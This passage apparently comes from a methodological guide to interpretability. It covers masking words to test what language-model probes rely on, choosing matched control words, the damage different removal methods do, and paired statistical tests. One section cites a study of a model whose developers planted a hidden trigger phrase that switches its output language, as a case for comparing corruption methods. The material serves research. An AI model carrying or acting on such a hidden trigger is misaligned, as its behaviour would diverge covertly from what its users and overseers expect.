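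This damage depended on the model and the prompt. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B answered all 240 questions correctly with the start of the note hidden. Llama did too when the question pointed to the relevant sentence, or when the prompt no longer offered "UNKNOWN" as an answer. Even then, hiding the early window weakened Llama's preference for the correct label over "UNKNOWN", but changed no answers.

The start of a text is an even more extreme case. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that when a model loses access to the first few tokens, its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, can jump by orders of magnitude. Keeping just four of those tokens prevents the jump, although they carry almost no meaning. A mask token keeps the first position occupied, but the researcher should still avoid control words there unless the target word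 is also there.

It is easy to forget to match the control word on position. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) compared function words inserted at boundaries in the text with a control inserted at random positions. Its results partly reflect this difference in position, a limitation noted in the paper.

### Equal numbers of tokens, unequal damage

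Two masks can hide the same number of tokens but remove very different amounts of information. Xiang (2026), in *Paragraph Boundaries Are Not White Space*, trained small language models that received each token's paragraph number as part of its position. In these models, tokens in different paragraphs attended less to one another than their distance alone would predict. Xiang expressed this reduction as a negative number, with 0 meaning no reduction, and asked whether a few influential tokens caused it.

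The influential tokens were the 5% that contributed most to the reduction. Xiang blocked attention to them from other paragraphs, without retraining the models, and compared the result with two random controls. One blocked attention to the same number of randomly chosen tokens. The other blocked attention to random tokens that together removed the same number of token pairs, each made up of a token and one in a different paragraph that could attend to it.

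| Tokens blocked | Wikipedia articles | Web pages | Python code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.481 | −0.305 | −0.772 |
| Influential tokens | −0.001 | +0.079 | −0.106 |
| Random, same number of tokens | −0.468 | −0.296 | −0.762 |
| Random, same number of pairs | −0.090 | +0.034 | −0.219 |

On the Wikipedia articles, blocking the influential tokens eliminated almost all of the reduction, while blocking the same number of random tokens barely changed it. The difference between the two is 0.467, but the difference from the control matched on pairs is only 0.089. Most of the effect therefore came from the amount of attention removed, regardless of which tokens were blocked.

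The two controls disagree because the influential tokens were mostly very common ones, such as "the", "and" and "of" in the Wikipedia articles, and common tokens take part in far more pairs than rare ones. Blocking the 5% most frequent tokens gave almost the same result as blocking the influential ones (−0.008 on the Wikipedia articles). In all three collections, the influential tokens still eliminated 14 to 18 percentage points more of the original reduction than random tokens matched on pairs did. Xiang calls the analysis exploratory, and each random control used only three draws.

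"Gun" and "cashier" may each be one token, although the rest of the sentence depends on one much more than on the other. A researcher who masks single words could instead choose a control word that receives as much attention from other tokens as the target word does. But the model may attend strongly to "gun" precisely because it signals danger, and a control word that receives as much attention may well be "pointed" or "shot", which also suggest danger. Matching on attention can therefore remove part of the reliance she wants to measure, so it works better as an additional control than as the only one.

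### Random draws, matched draws and why to report both

Random draws are simple, leave the researcher few choices and work in any sentence with a second content word. However, the excess drop may reflect a difference in length, position or frequency between the two words. Matched draws reduce that risk, but suitable words are scarce. Matching on four parts of speech, three frequency bands, three positions and two token counts gives 72 combinations, and a typical test sentence has perhaps six candidates.

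Strict matching can therefore discard most of the data. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) compared language models' grammatical judgements on sentences with common and with rare words. Requiring equal token counts left only 20.7% of the pairs. Accuracy on these was still 2.7 points lower for rare words, so token count didn't explain the difference. Matching also selected different sentences for each model, and the paper uses the matched analysis only as a check on the main result.

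The alternative is to match approximately and relax the criteria in a fixed order. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) did this for Pythia-160M, a small open model with public snapshots from throughout its training. They trained linear probes on the readout, which turns the last hidden state into a score for each possible next token. The readout has a row of numbers for each token, and the probes predicted from that row whether the token belonged to a category such as animals. The 35 categories came from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning. Tokens in a category may also resemble one another in frequency or length, so a probe could succeed without detecting anything about meaning.

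For each category, He and colleagues drew random sets of tokens matched on frequency, length in characters, the size of the token's row, whether the token began with a space, whether it was a special token, and its class, such as lowercase word or punctuation. They matched tokens using bins of similar values and relaxed the match if a bin was empty. They repeated the draw 20 times per category and trained a new probe on each set. After 1,000 training steps, all 35 real categories gave higher accuracy than the 95th percentile of their matched sets. Twenty draws are few for a statistical test, because even a category that beats all of them reaches a p-value of only 1/21, or about 0.048.

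They also trained a probe on the matching properties alone. Early in training it predicted some categories well, which confirmed the concern. From step 512 onwards, the probes on the readout had a higher median accuracy.

Even after matching on these properties, a category's test token had a variant in the training data, such as "Dog" for "dog", in 37% of cases. When the researchers kept all variants of a word on the same side of the split, median accuracy at the end of training fell from 0.874 to 0.841, and the probe for one category, nouns for relations, fell to chance. He et al. masked no words, but their bins, fixed relaxation rule and repeated draws can be used directly to choose control words.

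Reporting both kinds of control shows the effect of matching. Suppose probe A's control drop is 3 points with random words and 8 with words matched to "gun". The excess drop is then 15 points with the random control and 10 with the matched one, and the matched properties account for the 5-point difference. *What Do Tokenizer Comparisons Measure?* (2026) uses the same reasoning in a study of how to divide words into roots and other parts. One control assigned roots to words at random, and another shuffled the real assignment so that common roots stayed common. The difference between the two controls measures how much root frequency alone could explain.

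Stricter matching doesn't always weaken a result. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) removed selected attention heads, the separate units within an attention step, from a model that processes images and text. It compared the effect with that of removing 20 random sets of heads from the same layers, and 20 sets that also matched the selected heads in their attention to images. One selected set had a stronger effect than every set in the stricter control, but at least one set in the looser control had an effect at least as strong. Reporting only one control would have hidden this disagreement.

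Research on metaphor has used random masking as a control, while research on the word "morally" has used control words that fit the same sentence frame.

### A procedure for drawing controls

The following steps produce a random control and a matched control for the same test sentences. The cut-offs are suggestions, but the researcher should set them before seeing any drops on the test set.

1. List every form of the target word and its close synonyms, such as "guns", "gunman" and "firearm". Search the test sentences for them, and read the matches to remove false ones. Decide which forms to mask along with the target, and exclude all of them as control words.

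2. Run a part-of-speech tagger on each sentence and list the remaining content words. For each word, record its part of speech, grammatical role, frequency in a large corpus, number of tokens in the model under study, position and surprisal.

3. Count how often each candidate occurs in the two classes of the training data, adding 1 to both counts so that a rare word doesn't produce an infinite ratio. If the classes differ in size, divide by the number of sentences in each. Flag words with a ratio above 2 or below 1/2, and read through the rare ones, whose counts are unreliable.

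4. For the random control, mask each candidate in turn if the sentence has ten or fewer, and otherwise draw 20. Average the results within each sentence first, so that long sentences don't count for more than short ones. Compute the control drop with and without the flagged words.

5. Find out which properties matter most for this probe. Take separate sentences without "gun", mask their content words one at a time, and check which of the recorded properties best predict the drop.

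6. For the matched control, look for an unflagged word with the same detailed part of speech (such as singular noun), the same number of tokens, a similar frequency and a similar position. If there is none, relax the least important property from step 5 first. For part of speech, *Predictor Construction Can Reverse Multimodal Neural Contrasts* (2026) offers a fallback order from its method of replacing words in image descriptions: the same detailed category, then the same broad one, then any content word. If several words match equally well, use all of them and average.

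7. Check the match by trying to tell target words from control words using only their recorded properties. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) did this for the length of model responses, choosing the matching rule under which token count separated two groups of responses least well. If frequency or position still separates the words easily, tighten that criterion or adjust for the property in a regression.

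8. Compute the target drop and both control drops on the sentences that have a matched control. Report the random control on the full set as well, together with the number of sentences lost and how often each criterion had to give way.

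## Ways of removing a word and the damage each does

A well-matched control word can still give a misleading comparison if removing the words harms the two sentences differently. The examples so far have mostly replaced the word with a mask token, but researchers also delete words, swap them for other words or keep the model from using them when it processes the rest of the text. Each method removes something slightly different from the sentence and introduces its own changes, so the same probe can show a different drop under each.

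### Six operations on one sentence

The table removes "gun" from "The man pointed a gun at the cashier". The word's identity goes in every case.

| Operation | Result | What stays | What the operation adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask token | The man pointed a ___ at the cashier | Position, length, grammatical slot | A token that signals a missing word |
| Deletion | The man pointed a at the cashier | Only the other words, which close up | An ungrammatical join |
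| Underscore or other placeholder | The man pointed a _ at the cashier | Position, slot, usually length | Whatever the symbol tends to mean in ordinary text |
| Blocked attention | Same text, but the other tokens can't use "gun" | Position, length | A jump between the positions that attention can reach |
| Neutral word | The man pointed a thing at the cashier | Position, slot, usually length | The meaning of "thing" |
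| Substitute from a language model | The man pointed a finger at the cashier | Position, slot, usually length | A specific new meaning |

If the model splits the target word into three tokens, replacing each with a mask token preserves the input's length but reveals that the missing word was long or rare. Using a single mask token hides this but moves every later token two positions earlier. Either method works if the researcher also applies it to the control word.

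Blocking attention to "gun" has to start at the first layer. Otherwise, the hidden states of later tokens will already contain information from that word. Blocking also doesn't help when a probe reads the hidden state of "gun" itself, since that token is still in the text.

A language model often proposes "knife", or "gun" again, because the rest of the sentence makes such words likely. One solution is to try many substitutes and weight the probe's output by the probability of each:

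$$p(\text{danger}) = \sum_v p(v \mid \text{context})\; p(\text{danger} \mid \text{sentence with } v)$$

Suppose the model gives "gun" a probability of 0.5, "knife" 0.2 and "finger" 0.3, and the probe's danger probabilities for the three sentences are 0.95, 0.93 and 0.20. The average, weighted by the model's probabilities, is about 0.72. This estimates what the probe would output if the word were unknown, which is different from its output when the word is visibly missing.

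Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compared five methods of removing tokens. They trained BERT and its variant RoBERTa to classify the sentiment of film reviews and to judge whether one sentence follows from another, with ten random seeds each. They then used each method to remove the same randomly chosen 20, 50 or 80% of each text's tokens. Mask tokens and blocked attention lowered accuracy the least. For BERT on film reviews, setting the tokens' vectors to zero lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than using mask tokens did. For RoBERTa on film reviews, deletion lowered it by up to 4.72 points more than blocked attention did.

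Weighted substitutes often scored more than 10 points below the best method, although they should produce the most natural text. Hase and colleagues use accuracy to measure how normal the altered text is to the model. This measure is questionable for substitutes, because a word like "finger" adds evidence for the wrong label, while a mask token only removes evidence for the right one.

Yang, Getz and Wilcox (2026) also found a difference between deletion and blocked attention in *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning*. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on Wikipedia and tested whether the models preferred the grammatical sentence in pairs of sentences. Deleting the function words lowered accuracy more than blocking attention to and from them did. They conclude that the position of a function word helps the model even when its identity is hidden. Deletion also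 puts normally separate content words next to each other, which may explain part of the difference. The results with blocked attention varied more between training runs.

A third comparison comes from *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026). It used Gaperon-8B, a model whose developers had planted a hidden trigger, a three-word Latin phrase that switches its output from English to French. The researchers replaced the phrase's token vectors with either random noise or the vectors of common English words such as "the" and "of". They then restored the original hidden state of the last token at one layer and measured how much of the preference for French came back.

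| Layer restored | Recovery after noise | Recovery after neutral words |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1% | 47% |
| 7, 15 and 31 | Within about 3 points of the other method | Within about 3 points of the other method |

If Kulumba and colleagues had used only noise, they might have concluded that the last token carried almost no information about the trigger at layer 3. They attribute the difference to later attention steps, which still read the corrupted positions and couldn't use the noise. In 6 of 10 test cases, the noise made the model produce repeated characters, code fragments or other nonsense. Letting a model continue the altered text is therefore a quick way to spot a removal method that does too much damage, at least for models that generate text.

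### Models without a mask token

BERT learned from text in which mask tokens hid some words, so it can process a mask token as a missing word. Llama learned to predict the next token of intact text, and its vocabulary has no mask token. A researcher could add one, but its vector would be arbitrary because Llama never saw the token in training.

In *Word Form Matters*, Wei, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested whether Llama models use context to recognise scrambled words such as "relatinioshp". They replaced each hidden word with an underscore instead of deleting it, because deletion changes a sentence's length and disrupts its syntax. Their results were stable when they hid different random sets of words, which suggests that the choice of words mattered little. This doesn't test the effect of the underscore, because every version used it.

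An underscore has meanings of its own, since it appears in worksheets, forms and computer code. Even empty space can be harmful. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 59.1% of a set of exam questions correctly without padding. With padding up to 4,096 tokens, the results were:

| Padding | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Neutral text, visible | 57.5% |
| Neutral text, hidden from attention | 53.9% |
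| Whitespace, visible | 36.0% |

A symbol without content can evidently do more damage than ordinary words, though a single underscore is a far smaller change than thousands of blank tokens.

Researchers can block attention in any model whose internals they can edit, but this also does damage. In the same paper's retrieval experiment, where hidden filler lowered accuracy by 46 points, the damage grew with the length of the text. With the filler visible, accuracy was at least 96% at every length from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. With it hidden, accuracy was 93% at 8,000 tokens and 52% at 32,000. The paper recommends that anyone who hides text to study the effect of length also test visible neutral text at the same positions. The equivalent for a probe is to compare the results of blocking attention to a word with those of replacing it with a neutral word.

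For models like Llama, Madsen and colleagues also suggest additional training on text with random tokens masked or, if the model follows instructions, a prompt explaining that some of the content may be redacted. The prompt changes the hidden states, so the researcher would need to include it in all three conditions and in the probe's training data.

Replacing a single word with a neutral one that fits the grammar is probably the best default for Llama. Random frequent words, like those of Kulumba and colleagues, would give sentences like "The man pointed a of at the cashier". Rotating among "thing", "object" and "item" keeps the result from depending on one replacement. A second removal method is a useful check, and its results belong in a separate column. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) instead averages over deletion, blocked attention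 and mask tokens, which can hide a disagreement between them.

### Why unfamiliar input is a problem

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how much accuracy an image classifier can lose on out-of-distribution input. Their network correctly classified 76.68% of intact photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection. When they replaced a random 90% of each image's pixels with a constant value, accuracy fell to 0.5%. But new networks trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so the damaged images still contained most of the information the task requires, and the original network couldn't use it.

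Hooker and colleagues conclude that without retraining, nobody can tell whether accuracy fell because information was missing or because the input was unfamiliar. Hase and colleagues find this argument incomplete. They point out that the cause is clear for one trained model, because the researcher replaced some words and the output changed. A model trained on the altered text would be a different model.

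Hase and colleagues worry about what determines a model's output after a word is masked. Suppose BERT learns to classify the sentiment of single words, and a researcher then masks the word. The whole input is now a mask token, which never occurred in the sentiment data, so the training data can't have determined the prediction. The prediction depends largely on the random starting weights and on settings such as the learning rate. Most people who read that a word was "important" to a model don't expect such arbitrary factors to have influenced the result.

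A linear probe has the same weakness. Plain gradient descent changes its weights only by adding multiples of the training hidden states:

$$w = w_0 + \sum_i a_i h_i$$

Here $w_0$ is the starting weights and $a_i$ is a number for each training sentence. With 2,000 training sentences, the sum covers at most 2,000 independent directions. If each hidden state has 4,096 numbers, $w$ keeps its starting value in at least 2,096 directions. When a mask moves a hidden state by $d$, the probe's score changes by $w \cdot d$. Any part of $d$ in those untrained directions changes the score only through $w_0$. That change is arbitrary if the weights started at random, and zero if they started at zero.

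The researcher can test whether the probe's starting weights affect the results by training it from several random starts. If accuracy on intact text hardly varies between runs but the drops from masking the target and control words do, the drops partly reflect the starting weights. Stable drops are reassuring, but they don't prove that the language model processes the masked text normally, because its weights are the same in every run.

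### How far masked text moves

In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) examined classifiers built on BERT and RoBERTa. They ranked the words of each text by importance and replaced them one at a time with the models' token for unknown words. In film-review sentences, which averaged about 12 tokens, replacing two moved the internal representation far outside the region of real sentences. In Wikipedia comments, which averaged 97 tokens, two replacements made little difference. The evidence comes partly from two-dimensional projections, which can distort distances, but the effect of length is plausible. The cashier sentence has only eight words, so replacing "gun" may also move its representation far from those of real sentences.

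They also give an example in which the classifier's output stops making sense. The text, "The beautiful images and solemn words", comes from a positive review:

| Words removed so far | Probability of "positive", words replaced | Probability of "positive", words deleted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| beautiful | 97.6% | 98.6% |
| beautiful, images | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| beautiful, images, solemn | 71.7% | 88.0% |
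| beautiful, images, solemn, The | 86.0% | 94.2% |
| All except "words" | 94.8% | 94.6% |

The classifier's confidence first falls and then rises as more of the text is removed. By the end, it assigns a probability of almost 95% to the positive label for a text consisting of "words" and five unknown tokens. The removal method matters most at the third step, where the two probabilities differ by 16.3 points.

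BERT and RoBERTa also reacted very differently to masking. They had similar F1 scores for classifying toxic comments, 90.3 and 90.7, but the predicted label stayed the same throughout progressive masking for 9% of comments with BERT and 86% with RoBERTa. A stable label can be a strength, because about 91% of the comments were harmless and removing words from a harmless comment rarely makes it toxic. Crothers and colleagues advise against comparing models by their sensitivity to masking. The same caution applies to comparing the target drops of probes on two different language models.

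### When the control cancels the damage

Subtracting the drop caused by masking the control word removes the out-of-distribution effect only if both masks move the input equally far from normal text. Choosing the control word at random doesn't ensure this.

Replacing "gun" with "finger" may change the hidden state a lot and still produce an ordinary sentence, so distance from the original sentence does not measure distance from normal text. The researcher should compare masked hidden states with those of many intact sentences, for example by measuring the distance to the nearest few, and check whether these distances are similar in the target and control conditions.

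Comparing how far the target and control masks move a hidden state from normal text can reveal a bad match, but equal distances don't guarantee a good one for a linear probe, because only movement along its weight vector $w$ affects the score. Suppose both masks move the hidden state 10 units, but this movement lowers the score by 2 for the target mask and by 0.5 for the control. The excess drop then contains 1.5 points of generic damage on the log-odds scale. A researcher can't measure these two amounts directly, because the change in score also includes the effect of the lost information.

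The removal method affects how likely it is that removing the control word does similar damage to removing the target word. Deletion is risky when the target is a noun and the control is an adjective, because only the sentence that lost the adjective stays grammatical. Mask tokens leave a similar gap in both sentences, and neutral words that fit the context leave no gap. Whichever method is used, a single missing word matters less in a longer text.

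A destructive method also makes the subtraction less precise. In the trigger experiment, the model's preference between French and English varied widely across prompts after noise, but much less after neutral words. Measuring the control drop with noise would take many more sentences to reach the same precision.

### Making masked text familiar

Madsen and colleagues try to prevent the problem while fine-tuning RoBERTa for a task. They leave half the examples in each batch intact and mask a random share of the tokens, from 0 to 100%, in each of the others. Accuracy on intact text didn't fall on any of their 16 datasets, though training needed more passes through the data.

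The first test used texts with every token masked. Such a text reveals only its length, so a classifier should do at least as well on it as one that always gives the most common label. Models fine-tuned only on intact text did worse than this baseline, while those fine-tuned with masks matched it.

For partly masked texts, Madsen and colleagues used a statistical check called MaSF. It records the usual range of the model's internal values on randomly masked validation texts, then calculates how unusual each masked test text's values are. The test texts have words masked by an importance ranking, so they may not resemble randomly masked ones. Only the models fine-tuned with masks passed consistently. A low p-value is evidence that a text is out of distribution, but a high one doesn't prove that it is in distribution. Madsen and colleagues ran both checks before making their comparison with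 random masking.

Hase and colleagues had used similar training, in which they removed fixed shares of tokens. It lowered accuracy on intact text by 0.7 points on average and raised accuracy on altered text by up to 22.9 points. It also almost eliminated the differences between mask tokens, deletion, blocked attention and zero vectors. Those differences must have come mostly from the model's unfamiliarity with altered text, since the training didn't change what each method removes.

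A researcher can easily do the same for a probe by adding a copy of each training sentence with a random content word masked, keeping the label, and training the probe on both sets of hidden states. This adapts the probe to masks but not the language model, which stays fixed. It may also reduce the probe's reliance on "gun", which is what she wants to measure, because "gun" will be the masked word in some of the copies. That is fine if she plans to use the new probe, but she will learn little about an existing one.

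Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, avoid extra training by erasing only part of a word. They set randomly chosen elements of each token's vector to zero, zeroing more elements for tokens that a ranking marks as important. Their method scored a real ranking above a random one in 52.9% of cases, compared with 39.4% when they removed whole tokens. A researcher testing a probe could erase the same share of the target's vector and the control's. But part of the target word would remain, so the target drop would probably understate how much the probe relies on that word.

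### Retraining answers a different question

Hooker and colleagues turned their image experiment into a method called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They remove the pixels ranked as important from the training and test images, then train a new network and measure its accuracy. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) adapted the method to text, with random tokens as the comparison.

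Retraining a probe on masked text measures what a probe can learn without the word, rather than what the existing probe relies on. Suppose probe A from the earlier example, which fell from 92% to 74% when "gun" was masked, reaches 90% after retraining with "gun" masked throughout. The hidden states then contain enough other evidence to replace the word. If the retrained probe also reached only 74%, the word would be supplying information that this kind of probe can't get from the rest of the sentence.

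Hooker and colleagues showed the effect of retraining on artificial data in which only 4 of the 16 features carried information about the label. They removed the 12 uninformative features first. Accuracy soon fell without retraining, but with retraining it held until they began removing the informative features. The original model could use the uninformative features to cancel random noise they shared with the informative ones. A control word can help a probe in the same way, so the drop from removing it may reflect neither information about danger nor a reaction to an unfamiliar gap.

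Redundant words such as "gun" and "trigger" are a problem for retraining too, since a new probe may do equally well with only one of them. Hooker and colleagues therefore remove larger and larger shares of the input, because accuracy should fall sharply once the last redundant feature is removed.

### When the mask gives away the label

Masks can also become a cue during retraining. If the researcher replaces "gun" with a mask token throughout the original danger dataset, the mask appears in exactly the sentences that contained "gun". A retrained probe can label every sentence with a mask as "danger" and get 79.5% right, the same as the rule based on "gun". She might conclude that the other words contain plenty of evidence of danger, although the probe ignores them.

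*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem using a task in which a network has to tell whether an object is on the left or right of an image. If the researcher masks the object, the mask's location gives the answer. The paper also reports tests on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. A network that received only the pattern of masked pixels, without any colours, reached almost 80% accuracy with one method of ranking pixels, compared with 85% for full images.

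They describe the effect with mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much one variable reveals about another:

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x')$$

$C$ is the class, $M$ the pattern of masks and $x'$ the masked input. The left side determines how well a retrained classifier can do. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining words or pixels, which the researcher wants to measure. The second is the information in the masks alone. The third can offset the second, but is zero whenever the masks are visible in the input, as they always are with a reserved mask token. In the danger dataset, the labels carry 1 bit per sentence, and the presence of a mask provides about 0.36 bits of that.

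Rong and colleagues make the masks harder to detect by filling each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) points out that this only works for images. Averaging two words, such as "a" and "at", does not produce another word.

In text, the researcher can instead mask one word in every sentence, choosing "gun" where it occurs and another content word elsewhere. The probe then can't infer the label from the presence of a mask, although it might still infer it from the mask's position. If "gun" usually follows a verb and an article, a mask in that position can become the new cue, so the other masked words should have similar positions and grammatical roles. A neutral word such as "thing" also becomes a cue if it replaces only "gun". Masks could also have become cues in *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT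 models*, which masks words in both training and test.

To check, she can train a small classifier on the number and positions of the masks alone. With equal numbers of danger and harmless sentences, this classifier should get about 50% right. If it does much better, the retrained probe could be using the masks too, so the probe's accuracy doesn't show how much evidence of danger the remaining words contain.

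## Testing whether the two drops differ

Masking "gun" will almost never lower a probe's score by exactly as much as masking a control word, so the researcher has to decide whether the gap between the two drops could be due to chance. Testing each drop separately against zero doesn't compare them, so finding that only the target drop is significant doesn't establish that the probe relies on "gun".

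### Why two separate tests are not enough

*The difference between "statistically significant" and "not statistically significant"*, a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, compares two experiments that estimate effects of 25 and 10, each with a standard error of 10. The first effect is significant (p = 0.012) and the second is not. But the difference between them is 15, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²), or about 14, so chance could easily produce it.

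Suppose these were a probe's target drop and control drop in percentage points. Unlike Gelman's experiments, the two drops come from the same sentences, so they tend to be correlated. A sentence that the probe only just classifies correctly may lose its label under either mask. With a correlation of $r$, the standard error of the difference is

$$SE = \sqrt{SE_{\text{target}}^2 + SE_{\text{control}}^2 - 2r \, SE_{\text{target}} \, SE_{\text{control}}}$$

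At $r = 0$ the standard error of the difference is 14.1, as before. At $r = 0.8$ it is 6.3, so the same 15-point difference is significant. The separate tests can't distinguish these cases because neither uses $r$. For the same reason, two significant drops aren't evidence that the drops are equal.

Makin and Orban de Xivry recommend a single test that compares the two effects directly (*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, 2019). Many researchers still don't run one. Olivier, Brown and colleagues examined 200 papers whose titles claimed that an effect differed between males and females (*Claims of sex-dependent effects in the behavioral and brain sciences*, 2026). In 111, the researchers tested each sex separately and treated the differing p-values as a sex difference. Only 48 papers reported a direct comparison that supported the title.

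### One difference per sentence

For a direct test, the researcher calculates the excess drop of each sentence in log-odds:

$$d_i = \bar{z}_{\text{control},i} - z_{\text{target},i}$$

Here $z_{\text{target},i}$ is the probe's danger score for sentence $i$ with "gun" masked, and $\bar{z}_{\text{control},i}$ is the average score with each control word masked in turn. The table shows eight invented danger sentences, the first of which is the cashier sentence from the earlier log-odds example.

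| Sentence | Target drop | Control drop | Difference $d_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| 5 | 3.7 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 7 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| 8 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Mean | 2.3 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

A paired t-test uses only the last column. The differences have a standard deviation of 1.22, so

$$t = \frac{\bar{d}}{s_d/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{1.2}{1.22/\sqrt{8}} = 2.78$$

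With 7 degrees of freedom, the two-sided p-value is 0.027, and the 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from 0.2 to 2.2. If the researcher had treated the two columns of drops as unrelated samples, the standard error would have been 0.57 instead of 0.43, and the result would not have been significant.

A bootstrap gives an interval without assuming a normal distribution. The researcher draws eight sentences at random with replacement and averages their differences. One draw might contain sentences 1, 1, 3, 4, 6, 6, 7 and 8, with a mean of 1.31. She repeats this 10,000 times and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the means as the interval, here about 0.4 to 2.0. Bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow with so few sentences, but they work well with a few hundred. The method also works for accuracy, as long as each sentence's target and control results stay together in every draw.

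A permutation test measures how often a mean this large would occur if the target word were no different from the control. With one control word per sentence, swapping the two words reverses the sign of $d_i$, so eight sentences allow 2⁸ = 256 combinations of signs. The mean is at least 1.2 only when the negative differences add up to no more than 0.6 in size, which happens in 5 of the combinations. The one-sided p-value is therefore 5/256, or about 0.02.

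When each control score is an average, a better test than swapping signs is to pick the target at random from the target and control words in each sentence, for every permutation. In the cashier sentence, the drops are 3.2 for "gun", 1.7 for "pointed", 0.5 for "cashier" and 0.2 for "man". If each word in turn is treated as the target, with the other three as controls, the differences are 2.4, 0.4, −1.2 and −1.6. Swapping the sign for "gun" would give −2.4, which doesn't match the difference for any of the four words.

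With 200 sentences there are far too many combinations to list, so the researcher samples perhaps 10,000. If $m$ is the number of samples and $b$ the number with a mean at least as large as the real one, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{m+1}$$

Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain that $b/m$ is wrong because it can be zero, even though the real arrangement is itself one of the possible permutations. In their example, 30,000 genes are tested with 1,000 permutations each. Even if no gene had any effect, about 30 would get a p-value of exactly zero, and no correction for multiple tests could remove them. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) shows that adding the real arrangement to the sample has the same effect as adding 1 to both $b$ and $m$.

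### Sentences, draws and word types

A researcher who masks 20 control words in each of 200 sentences has 4,000 control scores but still only 200 sentences. Masking more words per sentence makes each sentence's control average more precise, but it doesn't show how the probe behaves on other sentences. Treating all 4,000 scores as independent would make the result look more certain than it is. Makin and Orban de Xivry illustrate this with a study of ten people, each measured twice. A correlation must reach 0.63 to be significant with ten observations, but only 0.44 if the researchers wrongly count twenty.

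Sentences may not be independent. "The man pointed a gun at the cashier" and "The man pointed a gun at the teller" are almost the same test. When sentences come from templates, the researcher should average the results within each template or resample whole templates.

A similar problem arises when she tests a claim about weapon words in general with only a few of them. Suppose she has 100 sentences each for "gun", "knife" and "bomb", and the mean excess drops are 2.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The overall mean is 1.0. If the excess drops for each word have a standard deviation of 1.2, a test over the 300 sentences gives a 95% interval of about 0.8 to 1.2. But a t-interval computed from the three word averages runs from −2.0 to 4.0. The data clearly show that the probe relies on "gun", but they provide little evidence about a fourth weapon word such as "grenade".

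With more word types, the bootstrap can reflect variation across both words and sentences. The researcher first draws words with replacement, then draws sentences for each of those words. This doesn't work with three words, because the resampled averages can't go below 0.3 even though a fourth word might have no effect. Reporting the three results separately is better. If her claim is only about "gun", resampling its sentences is enough.

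### Is the target word unusual?

The researcher can also compare the target drop with a set of control drops. She masks one randomly drawn control word in every sentence, calculates the drop for the whole test set, and repeats this 20 times. However large the target drop is, the p-value can't be lower than 1/21, or about 0.048, the same limit as for the 20 matched sets of He and colleagues. If she also counts unusually small target drops as evidence, the minimum doubles to 0.095, so no result can be significant at the 5% level. If she tests 12 layers and divides the 5% threshold by 12, she needs at least 239 control drops to reach significance, even with a one-sided test.

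With 20 controls, using $b/m$ would almost double the false positive rate. She would call the result significant if at most one control drop was as large as the target drop. By Phipson and Smyth's formula, this happens by chance in 2 of 21 cases, or 9.5%, instead of the intended 5%.

*Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses 20 random controls in a study of audio-language models, which accept speech as well as text. The models received people's descriptions of a picture in either form and classified each speaker as cognitively healthy or impaired. For each model and type of input, the researchers selected two sets of neurons (individual units in the feed-forward networks), each containing 0.5% of the total. One set was more often active for healthy speakers and the other for impaired speakers. The researchers set these neurons'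 activations to zero and measured how the model's answers changed.

Each set had 20 random controls with the same number of neurons as the set in every layer. Of the 24 sets, 7 had a significantly larger effect than their controls on both the probability and the log-odds of impairment. The four strongest changed the log-odds by 1.6 to 2.6, while their controls changed them by at most 0.17 on average. In the model Kimi-Audio, removing one set changed 88% of the correct "healthy" answers to "impaired", compared with 16% for random sets.

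A rank test could not have detected this, because its minimum of 1/21 is too high after a correction for 24 tests. Zhao and colleagues instead compared each real effect $x$ with the mean $\bar{y}$ and standard deviation $s_y$ of its $K$ controls:

$$t = \frac{x - \bar{y}}{s_y\sqrt{1 + 1/K}}$$

The researchers also used a stricter set of controls, with neurons about as active as the selected ones. In one test, removing the selected neurons lowered the log-odds by 2.51, while removing the stricter controls lowered them by 0.27 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.95. This gives an absolute $t$ of 2.3 and a p-value of about 0.03. The formula can produce p-values below 1/21 because it assumes that the control effects follow a normal distribution, which is hard to check with 20 values. To avoid that assumption, they also counted how many of the 24 real sets exceeded all 20 of their controls.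 Nine did, compared with about one expected by chance.

They warn against using a paired test over recordings to decide whether a set of neurons is special. When they applied such a test to the random sets alone, treating each in turn as the real one, 75 to 95% of them came out significant. Any two sets differ at least slightly in their effects, and a paired test can detect very small differences.

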